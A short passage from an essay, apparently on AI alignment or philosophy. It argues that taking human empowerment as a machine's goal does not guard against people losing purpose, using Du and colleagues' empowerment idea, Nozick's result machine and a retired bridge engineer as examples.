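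Making empowerment the goal does not help against a loss of purpose caused by machines that do everything well. Du and colleagues hoped that empowerment would leave the person as the main actor, with a robot clearing the corridor for her instead of carrying her down it. But if she can tell the robot to carry her anywhere she likes, her commands are also actions, and they determine where she ends up as surely as walking would. Nozick's result machine would not lower her empowerment, and a machine that could produce results beyond her own ability would raise it. If the retired bridge engineer could get a better bridge just by asking, she would be more empowered than she ever was at her drawing board, but she would still have no bridge to work on.
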